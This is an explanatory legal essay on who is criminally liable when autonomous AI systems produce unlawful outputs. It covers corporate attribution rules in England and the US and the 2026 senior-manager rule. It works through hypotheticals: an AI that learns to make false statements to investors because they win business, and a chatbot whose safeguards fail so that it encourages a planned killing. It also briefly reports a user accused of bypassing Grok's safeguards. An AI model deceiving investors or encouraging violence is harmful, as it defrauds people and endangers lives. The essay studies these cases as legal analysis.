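# Criminal responsibility for unlawful outputs of autonomous AI systems

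## How criminal law holds people and companies responsible

An unlawful output is text, images or code from an AI system that would be a crime, or the conduct part of a crime, if a person had produced it. Criminal responsibility for such outputs is the question of who, if anyone, is guilty when an AI system produces them. For example, a company's AI system might email investors false profit figures that no employee has read, or a public chatbot might advise and encourage a user who is planning a violent attack. Either output could do grave harm, though perhaps no human intended it or knew of it.

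Companies, like AI systems, have no minds, and since the nineteenth century courts and legislatures have had to decide when a company is guilty of a crime. Their answers are the obvious starting point for deciding criminal responsibility for AI outputs, but the UK and the US reached quite different ones.

### Conduct and fault

Most crimes have two parts. The conduct element (*actus reus*) is the act, omission or result that the offence forbids. The fault element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind that must accompany it. Someone who leaves a restaurant with another diner's umbrella, honestly believing it is their own, meets the conduct element of theft but lacks the fault element, so they are not guilty.

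Four kinds of fault come up again and again:

- **Intention** is acting in order to bring a result about. A man who throws a brick at a window because he wants it broken intends the damage. An English jury may also find intention where the defendant foresaw the result as virtually certain, wanted or not.
- **Knowledge** usually concerns facts. A dealer who watched the seller steal a bicycle, and then buys it, knows that it is stolen. Deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious generally counts as knowing.
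- **Recklessness** is seeing a risk and taking it without good reason. A woman who lets off fireworks in a hay barn, realising that the hay may catch, is reckless about the fire.
- **Negligence** is falling below the standard of a reasonable person, and it needs no awareness at all. A lodger who leaves a candle burning under a curtain and goes to bed without a thought is negligent.

American law grades fault in a similar way. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template on which many US states have drawn, says "purposely" where an English lawyer would say "intentionally", but the levels are much the same. The difference between the last two, recklessness and negligence, matters a good deal for AI. An engineer who never considered that a chatbot might encourage violence can be negligent about it but not reckless, whereas one who read test results showing that risk and released the model anyway may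 be both.

The kind of fault the prosecution must prove depends on the offence. In England, fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue, so carelessness is not enough. When a statute does not mention fault, English judges presume that Parliament meant to require it. Lord Reid restated this presumption in the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), which became the basis for much of English law on corporate crime. Parliament can override the presumption by creating strict liability offences, which require no fault for at least one part of the offence, and it has often done so to protect consumers.

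### Why nobody can prosecute the AI system

Criminal offences apply to persons. Under general interpretation Acts in Britain and the United States, "person" in a statute ordinarily includes companies and similar bodies as well as human beings. An AI system is not a person in law but software that somebody owns or runs, and it has no money to pay a fine and no liberty to lose. A court therefore does not have to decide whether a model has anything like an intention, because the model cannot be a defendant. Whether a legislature should give AI systems legal personality is a separate question from what a prosecutor can do today.

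That leaves the people and companies around the system. The developer trains the model and sets its safeguards. The deployer runs the system for its own purposes or offers it to others. The user types the requests. One company can fill two of these roles, as when a developer offers its own chatbot to the public. Some cases have no user in the ordinary sense. If a bank sets a system to write to investors unattended, the bank is the deployer and the investors only receive the messages. Users are mostly individuals, to whom the ordinary rules apply. Developers and deployers are mostly companies, and to hold a company responsible the prosecution also needs a rule of attribution, which treats a human's act and state of mind as the company's own.

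### The American rule: the company answers for its staff

Older English writers doubted that a company could commit a crime. Blackstone, in the eighteenth century, thought that a corporation's members could commit crimes but the corporation itself could not. The US Supreme Court dismissed this view as an "old and exploded doctrine" in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the source of the modern American rule.

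For most of the period, the railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds, and federal law forbade the railroad to favour particular customers. Two of its traffic managers feared that a Detroit dealer would ship the sugar by water instead, so they agreed by letter that the dealer should in effect pay 18 cents. The customers paid the full rate and then claimed the difference back. A jury convicted both the company and the assistant traffic manager. The court fined the manager $1,000 on each of six counts and the company $18,000 on each, or $108,000 in all.

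On appeal the railroad argued that a fine on the company punished innocent shareholders, and that a crime could never be the company's act because no board could lawfully authorise one. The US Supreme Court rejected both arguments. Civil courts already made companies pay for wrongs that their agents committed on the job and for the company's benefit, and punishing the company for its agents' crimes went, in the Court's words, "only a step farther". The Court's justification was practical. The company had profited, it could act only through agents, and the laws against rebates had proved unenforceable while only individuals faced punishment. The Court saw no good reason why companies should not be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents", provided the agents were acting within their authority.

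The case decided less than its reputation suggests, because the statute, the Elkins Act of 1903, had its own clause treating the acts of a carrier's employees as the carrier's. The main dispute was whether Congress could constitutionally enact that clause. But the court's reasoning was broader, and later federal courts applied it to offences whose statutes have no such clause. Under the resulting rule, *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), a company is guilty when an employee or other agent commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee's rank is irrelevant, and it is generally no defence that the employee was disobeying company policy.

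### The English rule: only the directing mind counts

English judges were more reluctant to convict anyone, including a company, for another person's guilt. They often held employers responsible for what their staff did in strict liability offences, but for offences that require fault they developed the identification doctrine, under which only the minds of those who direct a company count as the company's mind. The doctrine grew out of a 1915 shipping case. In 1956 Lord Denning compared a company to a human body, with directors and managers as its brain and ordinary employees as its hands. The *Tesco* case later set the doctrine's limits.

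In September 1969 a Tesco supermarket in Northwich advertised Radiant washing powder on a window poster at 2s. 11d., a shilling off. The cut-price packets had sold out, and the evening before, an assistant had refilled the shelf with full-price packets without telling the store manager, Mr Clement. He failed to check the shelf but still wrote "All special offers O.K." in his daily record. A pensioner who had come in for the offer had to pay 3s. 11d., and complained. The magistrates fined Tesco £25.

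Misleading customers about a price was an offence that needed no fault. Tesco relied on a statutory defence that the offence was due to "another person" and that Tesco itself had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The defence therefore depended on whether the store manager counted as Tesco or as "another person". If he counted as Tesco, his carelessness was the company's and the defence failed.

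The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that Mr Clement did not act as the company. Lord Reid reasoned that a company has no mind or hands and "must act through living persons", but that only some of those persons act *as* the company. These are the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers, along with anyone to whom the board has delegated part of its own functions with full discretion to act independently of instructions. He expressly refused to include every employee who does brain work or exercises some managerial discretion under orders. Mr Clement had a staff of about 60, but his store was one of several hundred, and a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director stood between him and the board. The board had set up this chain of command and stayed in control of it. Mr Clement's mistakes therefore did not count as Tesco's, and the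 company was acquitted.

By contrast, the American rule in *New York Central* attributes a store manager's acts and state of mind to the company when he is doing his job for the company's benefit.

Within weeks of the decision, in May, the MP Charles Fletcher-Cooke protested in the House of Commons that nobody passing the Act had imagined a large company could escape liability by blaming one of its managers (Hansard, 1971). The minister replied that the decision did not significantly affect the protection for shoppers. Lord Reid had anticipated the complaint that the ruling favoured big firms over small shopkeepers, and had answered that Mr Clement was the shopkeeper's counterpart and could be prosecuted himself. That answer is fair about Mr Clement's position, but it concedes the main point that in a big firm the employee is exposed to liability and the company is not.

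The difficulty grew as companies became larger. Where one director runs everything, that director's crime is the company's crime. In a bank with dozens of divisions, board members rarely commit the crime or know about it. Soon after *Tesco*, the Court of Appeal quashed a company's corruption conviction in *R v Andrews-Weatherfoil*, holding that not every "high executive" or departmental manager can make a company guilty. In 2018 the High Court refused to revive fraud charges against Barclays over its 2008 emergency fundraising. It held that, because the board had kept the final say over the deals, not even the chief executive or the finance chief was the bank's directing mind in making them.

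The government later accepted the criticism. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) acknowledge that employees with significant control over whole areas of a large business may not be "controlling enough" for the *Tesco* test, even when they have the authority to do large-scale harm.

### The senior-manager rule

In November 2020, ministers asked the Law Commission, which advises on changes to the law of England and Wales, to assess options for reform. It published an options paper in June 2022. The Law Commission's *Corporate criminal liability* project page describes the concern that large companies such as banks had proved disproportionately hard to prosecute for economic crimes that senior managers committed in the company's name and for its benefit.

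In its paper, the Law Commission set out several options for Parliament without choosing between them. Parliament could keep the identification doctrine as it was. It could attribute an offence to a company whenever a member of senior management engaged in it, consented to it or connived in it, with or without a provision that the chief executive and chief financial officer always count as senior management. It could create new offences of failing to prevent fraud, human rights abuses, ill-treatment or computer misuse. Other options, which did not concern attribution, included publicity orders against convicted companies, administrative fines and duties to report on anti-fraud procedures. The Law Commission also set out principles, one of which departs sharply from *Tesco*. Under that principle, it should be possible to convict a company of an offence of negligence on the basis of collective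 negligence, even if no single person in the company was negligent. Parliament has not made this a general rule.

Parliament did take up the senior-management option, in two steps. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty when a senior manager committed one of a list of economic crimes, such as fraud or false accounting. In February 2026 the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) noted that the rule had not yet featured in any publicised case. Parliament then widened it. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* repealed the 2023 version and, from 29 June 2026, applied the same test to every offence in the law of England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the clause went through "quietly and completely unchanged", and rates the Act as arguably the most significant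 step yet in making companies easier to convict. The widening is substantial for AI because the 2023 list included making fraudulent statements to investors but not offences such as encouraging a violent attack, which the test now covers.

Under section 250, if a senior manager of a company or partnership commits an offence while using powers that they have, or appear to have, in the job, "the organisation also commits the offence". The Home Office explains that the section adds a route to conviction and leaves the older common law doctrine untouched, so prosecutors can use either.

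The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines a senior manager as an individual who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole organisation or a substantial part of its activities, or in actually running them. Parliament borrowed the wording from the 2007 corporate manslaughter legislation. According to the Home Office, the definition normally covers directors and chief officers, whether or not they sit on the board, as well as people in strategic compliance roles and those with a significant part in a function such as human resources. The test is the work a person does, regardless of job title, pay or employment status, so a contractor could qualify.

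This extends well beyond the board. The Financial Conduct Authority has its own list of senior management roles in financial firms, but Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, warns that it does not match the group covered by section 250. It gives the example of the head of a £200m business line, who can fall within section 250 without being on the regulator's list. The word "substantial" makes the outer limit of the group unclear. The Law Commission's options paper had suggested that the manager of a single store would not usually be caught, while the people running one of a media company's two newspapers would be. The answer is less clear if the company owns twenty newspapers. At an AI developer, whoever decides when models are ready for release would very probably qualify, while an engineer who maintains one content filter very probably would not. Whether the head of a safety team qualifies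 would depend on how much that person actually decides.

In its notes on the Bill, the Home Office takes the view that a manager acts within their authority if the act is of a type they had authority to do, or that a person in that position would ordinarily do. The manager doesn't need authority to commit the crime itself, because no company gives that authority and the test would never be met. The Home Office's example is a finance chief who deliberately misstates the company's financial position. Making statements about the accounts is part of the job, so the company is liable for the fraud too. "Apparent" authority extends this to powers that the company has led outsiders to believe the manager holds. According to Travers Smith's briefing on the final Act, the notes to the Act repeat the same test.

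Unlike the American rule, section 250 does not require the crime to benefit the company. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) concludes that a company can be liable even when it is the victim of its own manager's offence. Travers Smith, more cautiously, leaves the question to the courts. The wording favours Osborne Clarke's reading, but a judge might well be reluctant to convict a company of stealing from itself.

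An organisation is not liable if all of the conduct took place outside the UK and the organisation would not have committed the offence had the conduct been its own. The Home Office had in mind a foreign company operating wholly abroad, with a manager who is subject to certain British laws everywhere because they are a British citizen. The exception is narrow. An organisation can be liable even for conduct wholly abroad if the offence itself extends to the organisation's acts overseas, as bribery does for British companies. The section also covers bodies incorporated outside the UK, so an American developer is not exempt merely for being American.

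A company charged with failing to prevent fraud can defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures to stop it. Section 250 provides no such defence. Hargreaves (2026) concludes in *Section 250* that companies are exposed to liability however good their compliance framework is. Good compliance may still persuade a prosecutor not to charge, or a judge to pass a lighter sentence.

Under section 250, a company can be convicted of bribery because the head of one division paid a bribe in secret, even if the board had forbidden bribery, trained its managers and checked on them. Calling the company a briber in that case seems to misdescribe what it did, and a board that expects no credit for its precautions has some reason to keep a manager's crime quiet. The reply to this objection is that a large company acts through the people who run its divisions, and that if it could defend itself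 by pointing to its policies, it would soon be as hard to convict as it was under *Tesco*. I think the objection is stronger for a rogue manager than for one who was pursuing the board's targets, but section 250 treats the two alike.

### Every one of these rules starts with a guilty human

In the false profits example, the simplest case is that the finance chief told the AI system to inflate the figures. The finance chief has then committed fraud, the system was only the means, and section 250 makes the company guilty as well. Both would also be guilty under American federal law, and the company would be guilty even if the instruction had come from a junior analyst trying to help it.

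Suppose instead that nobody gave such an instruction. The AI system produced the figures and sent them out itself, and no one at the company read them or suspected they might be false. An American prosecutor needs an employee or agent whose knowledge and purpose can be attributed to the company, and here there is none. Under *Tesco* the prosecutor needs a dishonest directing mind, but the directors knew nothing. Section 250 requires a senior manager who "commits an offence", and the Act defines a senior manager as an individual, so an AI system cannot be one, however much of the business it runs. In 2023 Parliament widened the group of people whose crimes can be attributed to a company, and in 2026 it widened the range of crimes, but neither change helps the prosecutor here because no one in that group has committed a crime.

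## When an AI output would be a crime if a person had produced it

False profit figures sent to investors look like fraud even when nobody at the company committed fraud. The definition of an unlawful output reflects this resemblance, since it depends on what would follow if a person had produced the output. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) use almost the same test for what they call "AI crime", and admit that it is a loose shorthand. How loose it is varies by offence, because some offences depend almost entirely on the content of the words or pictures and others on what the person behind them was thinking.

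### What the output supplies and what a person must add

Asking whether an output would be a crime if a person had produced it works best for images of child sexual abuse. English law makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child, or a computer-made image that looks like one. The image alone is enough to establish that it is unlawful, whoever or whatever produced it. Panattoni (2025) points out in *Generative AI and criminal law* that this is the only content whose mere creation is a crime under EU law. For most other material, such as terrorist propaganda, the crime is spreading it. England has also made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, but the image alone does not show whether the person consented.

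Most content offences need a good deal more than content. The table gives some English examples.

| Offence | What the output can supply | What else the prosecution must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Making an indecent image of a child | The image | Knowledge that it is, or is likely to be, such an image |
| Fraud by false representation | A false or misleading statement | Dishonesty, knowledge that it is or might be untrue, and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss |
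| Threatening to kill | The threat | Intention to make the recipient fear that it is real |
| Making tools for computer crime | Working malicious code | Intention that someone should use it for a computer crime |
| Encouraging suicide | Words capable of encouraging suicide | Intention to encourage it |
| Encouraging terrorism | A statement to the public that a reasonable person would probably take as encouragement | Intention or recklessness |
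| Being an accessory to murder | Advice or encouragement | Intention to help or encourage, and a murder by someone else |

Suppose a chatbot tells an investor that a company made £40m last year when it actually lost £10m. Writing the same sentence would be fraud for a finance director who knew the truth and wanted the investor's money, but no crime for a clerk who had misread a spreadsheet. Whether the output would be a crime "if a person had produced it" therefore depends on what that person is assumed to have known and intended. Advice on how to kill someone would make a person an accessory to murder only if someone else then committed the murder, so that must be assumed too.

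The workable way to read the definition is to imagine a person presenting the same content to the same audience in the same circumstances, ignoring that person's state of mind. This isolates the conduct part of the offence, which is why the definition refers to conduct. It also makes the category very wide, since even a chatbot's simple error about profits counts as an unlawful output. Calling an output unlawful therefore raises the question of guilt but does not settle it.

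Melissaris (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, criminal acts, criminal responsibility*, thinks that even this concedes too much, because comparing the system with a human offender assumes what has to be proved, that somebody has done wrong. Melissaris also argues that the conduct element has mental content. To make a false representation, someone must consciously control what they write or say, and be able to picture a world in which the statement could be untrue and another person could rely on it. Melissaris calls this capacity imagination, and argues that anything without it cannot perform the act of fraud, let alone have the required fault.

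That is a serious argument against saying that an AI system itself defrauds anyone, but a person or company may still have made the representation. A company acts consciously, through its staff, when it sets a system to email its investors, and the emails go out in its name.

### Whose act is the output?

Since the system is not a legal person, its output can be a criminal act only if it counts as the act of the user, the deployer or the developer. Whether it does often depends on the verb that defines the offence. A user who asks an image generator for an illegal picture and gets one has "made" it, much as a photographer makes a picture with a camera. But a user who asks for terrorist propaganda and keeps it on a laptop has not published anything. When a system emails customers without supervision, the deployer is the obvious maker of the statements because it chose the audience and put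 its name to them.

The developer is usually further removed from the output. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that makes no proposals for reform, lists seven stages in building and running an AI system, from collecting training data to monitoring the finished product. A different company, in a different country, may handle each stage. Panattoni distinguishes developers that host their own chatbot, who can monitor how people use it, from those that release a model for anyone to download, who cannot. A court would find it much easier to treat a hosted chatbot's reply as the company's act than to blame a developer for the output of a downloaded model that a stranger has altered.

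A company might also argue that the system's unpredictable behaviour broke the chain of causation between the company's conduct and the output. The Law Commission raises this possibility without endorsing it. English courts usually accept that the chain is broken when another adult has made a free and informed decision to do the harm. The argument is much less convincing when the supposed break comes from software that the defendant switched on.

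### Using a blameless agent

Under the long-standing doctrine of innocent agency, a person who uses a blameless agent, such as a young child or someone they have deceived, to carry out a crime commits that crime themselves. Abbott and Sarch give the example of an adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver illegal drugs.

The agent need not follow the plan. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had not planned for the boy to give the poison.

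Hallevy's *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) extended the idea to AI as "perpetration via another". A fraudster who instructs an AI system to deceive investors is in the adult's position, and the system is in the child's. On the reasoning in *Michael*, it should not matter that the system told lies the fraudster had not thought of. Abbott and Sarch suggest that the doctrine may be unnecessary, because if the system is merely a tool, the fraudster has committed fraud with it.

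In all these cases, however, somebody wanted the result or at least knew it would happen. Innocent agency attributes the agent's act to the person behind it only if that person already has the fault the crime requires. Abbott and Sarch imagine a program that buys class materials for new Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to buy radioactive material on the dark web. It has the material delivered to student housing, and students die. The programmers and the university had lawful aims and took reasonable care. Nobody intended or foresaw the deaths, so nobody used the program as an agent to cause them. If a reasonable person would not have foreseen the risk either, a charge based on negligence also fails.

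Abbott and Sarch call such cases "Hard AI Crime". They expect them to be rare, because almost all crimes involving AI will trace back to a culpable person.

### The investor example

The first of two test cases comes from the Law Commission. A company uses an autonomous AI system for all its communications with current and potential investors. The system learns that people are more likely to sign agreements if it makes false statements about the company's investment products, and it starts making them. It writes and sends the messages without human input or review, and no employee knows that the statements are false. The false profit figures are a variant of the same case.

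The obvious charge is under section 89 of the *Financial Services Act 2012*, which carries up to ten years in prison. Parliament did not write it with AI in mind, and the official notes to the Act explain that it largely restates an offence from earlier financial services legislation. Apart from a link to the UK, the prosecution must prove that:

1. the defendant made a statement that was false or misleading in a material respect;
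2. the defendant knew this, or was reckless about it; and
3. the defendant intended the statement to induce someone to make an investment agreement, or was reckless about whether it might.

The section also covers inducing people not to enter agreements and dishonestly concealing material facts. Concealment does not help the prosecutor here, because a person cannot dishonestly conceal a fact they do not know.

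The statements were false, and the Law Commission assumes for the sake of argument that the company made them. Inducement also looks easy to prove, since the company runs the system partly to win investment. The difficulty is proving that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were.

The company knew that the system was making statements, but nobody read the messages, so it did not know that the system was making any particular one, and the knowledge requirement is not met. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk and an unreasonable decision to take it, and the Law Commission sees difficulty in establishing either. Nobody may have considered that the system would start lying to win business, or the risk may have seemed so remote, given how the company had developed and trained the system, that using it was reasonable.

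The doubt about awareness seems overstated. A person can be reckless about false statements in general without having any particular one in mind. The Law Commission says it is well known that AI systems produce convincing falsehoods, and it criticises lawyers who rely on their output without checking it. An executive who put such a system in charge of investor relations would struggle to claim that they had never thought of the risk. The better defence is that the risk was reasonable to take, which would depend on factors such as how often the system made errors in testing and whether anyone checked a sample of its emails.

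The prosecutor must also show that the right person had the required awareness. In England, an engineer's private worry about the system would not normally be attributed to the company.

### The attack example

In the second test case, a developer offers its own chatbot to the public. Over several days, a man tells the chatbot that he plans to kill people at his former workplace. The developer has trained the chatbot to refuse to help with such plans, and it usually does, but in this conversation the safeguards fail. The chatbot advises him on when the building will be busiest, tells him his anger is justified and urges him to go through with the plan. He kills two people. The developer's staff knew from testing that the safeguards sometimes fail in long conversations, but none of them saw this conversation or knew of this man. The facts are invented, though a criminal investigation in Florida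 concerns similar allegations.

The man is guilty of murder. If a friend had sent him the same messages, the friend could face two charges in England. One is encouraging or assisting an offence under the Serious Crime Act 2007. That offence is complete once the friend has sent the messages, so the friend would be guilty even if the police had stopped the man at the door. The other is being an accessory to murder, which requires the murder to take place.

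Both charges require more than carelessness. An accessory must intend to help or encourage. For the 2007 offence, it can be enough that the friend believed the murder would happen and the messages would encourage it. Abbott and Sarch say American law similarly requires an accomplice to intend the other person's crime or know that it will happen. The developer's staff had no such intention, belief or knowledge.

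This makes the attack example harder to prosecute than the investor example in one respect. Recklessness satisfies section 89, so an email showing that an executive noticed the danger of false statements and ignored it could lead to a conviction. A similar email about violent users would not prove that the executive intended to encourage a murder or believed that one would follow. The prosecutor would need a different charge, such as manslaughter by gross negligence.

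The attack example is less troubling in another respect, because a human is guilty, whereas in the investor example there may be no one to convict. Panattoni distinguishes "malicious" interactions with AI, in which a person sets out to commit a crime, from "dangerous" ones, in which a lawful activity causes serious harm that nobody intended. The conversation in the attack example is malicious on the user's side and dangerous on the developer's. Convicting the user meets much of the demand for justice, but leaves open whether the developer should be held responsible for its part.

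### The responsibility-gap argument

Many writers regard this outcome as a defect in the law. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named it the "responsibility gap" in 2004 and, as Melissaris recounts, proposed to deal with it by curbing the spread of the technology. Applied to criminal law, the argument goes like this:

1. An AI system's output has done serious harm, and would be a serious crime if a person had produced it with the necessary fault.
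2. The system cannot be guilty, because it is not a legal person.
3. No human had the necessary fault.
4. A company can be guilty only if a human's fault counts as its own.
5. Therefore nobody is guilty.
6. When harm of this kind occurs, somebody ought to be guilty.
7. Therefore the law is defective and needs to change.

The third premise, that no human was at fault, is a factual claim that a thorough investigation will often disprove. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024), in *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, which they wrote as independent experts for a Council of Europe committee, also reject the excuse that the system acted on its own. A zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage cannot plead that tigers are uncontrollable. In their view, the unpredictability of AI is what creates a duty of care.

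Anyone who deploys an AI system can foresee that it will go wrong somehow, even if they cannot foresee how. If that were enough for negligence, developers and deployers would be guilty whenever harm occurred, however careful they had been. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez call this the "negligence dilemma" and suggest that states might limit criminal liability to people who depart from state-of-the-art standards or fail to take reasonable measures against the risk. A useful chatbot that gives false and possibly defamatory information once in 10,000 uses might then count as a socially acceptable risk.

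This is a sensible way to handle offences of negligence, but it does little to resolve the two test cases, because carelessness is not enough for an offence under section 89 or for encouraging a murder. If the staff were only careless, the third premise is still true for those offences.

The Law Commission questions the sixth premise, that somebody ought to be guilty. People already suffer harm for which nobody is liable, and only certain conduct is criminal. A gap therefore calls for reform only if it is unsatisfactory given the purposes for which the law imposes liability. If an honest employee misreads a ledger and sends investors the wrong figures, the investors may lose as much as they would to a fraudster, yet few people would want to convict the employee or the company. If an AI system makes the same sort of mistake, it is hard to see why somebody should be guilty of a crime.

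The reply works less well for the Law Commission's version of the investor example, in which the system makes false statements *because* they bring the company money. The false statements will continue until someone checks, and the company has little reason to check if it is safe from prosecution as long as nobody knows about them. This is much closer to fraud than a misread ledger is, and it is a better argument for reform than the size of the loss.

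Panattoni goes further, arguing that civil claims and regulation may not be enough in the long run because only criminal law publicly condemns the wrong. On this view, "a crime occurs" even when it is hard to find a guilty mind, and the law might instead identify a "guilty system" of people and machines. Melissaris's objection applies here, since the dispute is about whether a crime has occurred without a guilty mind. Panattoni also accepts that it is too early to say whether the harms will be serious enough to justify new offences.

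### Convicting the AI system itself

The second premise, that the system cannot be guilty, is true today, but a legislature could change that. Hallevy is the best-known advocate of such a change, and he calls his proposal the direct liability model. On his view, nothing should prevent the conviction of an AI system that meets every element of an offence, both conduct and fault. Courts already convict companies, which are not human either.

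Abbott and Sarch develop the case for punishing AI systems in more detail, although they ultimately reject it. Punishing a system, for instance by destroying it, would cost its developer or owner money and so encourage them to build safer ones. A conviction would also give victims official recognition that what happened to them was wrong.

They suggest that courts could assess fault by looking at how the system behaves. They borrow an account of intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman, on which someone who intends a result works towards it and changes approach when something isn't working. If the system in the investor example tracks which messages lead to signed agreements and rewrites the others to match, it arguably intends to induce investors to sign. A system could similarly be said to "know" that a statement is false if it would say so when asked and relies on its falsity in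 its planning.

The first of three main objections to prosecuting an AI system is that it would need legal personality before a court could try it. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds. The Law Commission describes personality as a bundle of rights and duties that the law can grant in different sizes, and notes that temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of it. It lists closing liability gaps among the reasons for extending personality to AI systems. But developers could use the system as a "liability shield", leaving it to take the blame while they kept the profits. A fine would also have no effect unless the system had assets of its own. Abbott and Sarch add the risk of "rights creep". Even if a legislature gave AI systems only duties, rights might follow, as they did for American companies, whose political speech now has constitutional protection.

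The second objection is that an AI system cannot be culpable. Criminal law condemns people for giving too little weight to the interests of others, and a system that cannot weigh reasons is not open to blame. Abbott and Sarch answer that the law already treats companies as culpable when their procedures show disregard for others, and could treat AI systems in the same way. But a company gathers information and makes decisions through people, who can understand the law and be ashamed of breaking it. The comparison is weakest for Hard AI Crimes, where it is most needed, because no such person is behind the harmful decision. Abbott and Sarch concede that attributing a human's state of mind to the AI system, as the law does for companies, is unlikely to work in these cases.

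The third objection is that punishment would be pointless. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez argue that a chatbot cannot understand retribution or go to prison, and they see no present need for a new kind of legal person. Deleting the system would affect its owner, but a regulator with the right powers could order that without a criminal trial. If the aim is to make the owner more careful, the law can penalise the owner directly. The Law Commission mentions that systems which could be liable might have an incentive to behave safely. That would require systems that respond to the threat of punishment, and a developer able to build one could presumably train it to obey the law instead.

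Abbott and Sarch think the disadvantages of punishing AI outweigh the benefits. Some writers would instead attribute the system's state of mind to the company that runs it, which avoids creating a new legal person. Abbott and Sarch prefer to make a "Responsible Person" answerable for each system. For a commercial product, this would normally be the manufacturer or supplier, and could be a company. The Responsible Person would have a legal duty to supervise the system, and would commit a crime by negligently or recklessly failing to do so. Because the Responsible Person would be convicted for their own failure, the court would not have to decide what the AI system intended or knew.

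## When a user, developer or executive is personally guilty

Making a Responsible Person answerable for each AI system would take new legislation, but ordinary criminal law already covers many of the people behind these systems. A Shanghai court has sent two developers to prison for what their chatbot wrote, and prosecutors in Florida and Paris are investigating much larger companies. In every such case, the prosecutor has to find someone who wanted the unlawful output or knew enough about it to be blamed.

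### The user who asks for it

A person who commits a crime with an AI system's help is as guilty as if a friend had helped. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, treats this as the most straightforward case, because AI's involvement does not change what the prosecution must prove about the user. The Florida Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, cites a 135-year prison sentence for an offender who possessed child sexual abuse material, some of it AI-generated.

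The user's request is usually the best evidence of what they knew. Someone who asks an image generator for an illegal picture knows what kind of picture to expect, but a user who asks for a family beach scene and gets an indecent image of a child has not knowingly made one. Keeping the image after seeing it may be a separate offence.

Developers prefer to blame users. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has sued a user it accuses of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images. But a user's guilt does not clear the developer, because more than one person can be guilty of the same crime.

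### The developer as principal offender

A principal offender commits the crime directly instead of helping someone else commit it. Developers rarely intend the harm their systems do, so a prosecutor who wants to convict one as a principal normally needs an offence that requires only recklessness or negligence. Such an offence usually exists when somebody has died.

American lawyers often start with the prosecution of Ford over the Pinto, a small car of the 1970s. Three people died in Indiana when their Pinto's fuel tank caught fire, and prosecutors charged Ford itself with reckless homicide, arguing that its executives knew of a dangerous design flaw and left it alone to save money. The jury acquitted, but juries do not give reasons, so the verdict did not settle whether ignoring a known defect can be reckless. Just Security concludes that prosecutors can bring such a charge against a manufacturer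 that meant no harm, but will find it hard to win.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and instead charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show and later pleaded guilty. Just Security cites the case as a sign of how hard it is to blame engineers for harm they did not clearly foresee. The case also shows prosecutors charging the person closest to the accident, whom Uber had put in the car to watch the road. In the investor example, nobody reads the emails before they go out, so a prosecutor would have to look at whoever decided that the system could run unattended.

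Just Security uses a case about dogs as an example of recklessness that did lead to a conviction. Marjorie Knoller kept two large, aggressive dogs in a Californian apartment building. There had been about 30 incidents in which they were out of control or threatened people and other dogs. Neighbours and professionals had advised her to muzzle and train them, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. The dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway, and a jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder. A long dispute over the legal test followed, in which the California Supreme Court held in 2007 that the charge required awareness of endangering another person's life.

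According to Just Security, the nearest AI equivalent would be a developer who receives repeated, credible warnings that its model is contributing to specific, imminent and serious harm, but still refuses to adopt feasible and widely recognised safeguards. General awareness that people might misuse the model would probably not be enough.

The attack example falls between the car and dog examples, because the developer's staff knew the safeguards were weak but did not know about this man. The most likely charge in England is gross negligence manslaughter. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant owed the victims a duty of care and breached it, that the breach created a serious and obvious risk of death and caused the deaths, and that the breach was bad enough to be criminal. Test results in which the chatbot encouraged users who said they were about to kill someone would be strong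 evidence of the risk.

Causation is the bigger obstacle. An English court would probably treat the man's own decision to kill as breaking the chain of causation, so a grossly careless developer might escape conviction. The investor example does not have this problem, because no other human decision comes between setting the system to work and the false statement.

### The developer as accomplice

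An accomplice is liable for a crime that someone else chose to commit, so the user's free choice is no defence for the accomplice. The difficult issue is the accomplice's state of mind. Under US federal law, according to Just Security, a person who aids and abets a crime must do something to further it and must want it to succeed, so knowing about it is not enough. Abbott and Sarch give a less strict account, in which knowing that the crime will happen can be enough. American states differ on whether knowledge is enough.

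Businesses seldom say that they want their customers to commit crimes, so prosecutors have to infer that intention from their conduct. Backpage.com was a classified advertising site that the US Department of Justice called the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads. In 2018 the department seized the site and indicted seven people who had created or managed it. The indictment alleged that staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from ads and published the rest, coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderation, and capped the number of reports sent to the national centre for missing and exploited children. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified against the others, and a jury convicted three more officers on some of the charges. The prosecution relied mainly on a statute against promoting unlawful businesses rather than on accomplice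 liability, but that statute requires a similar intention.

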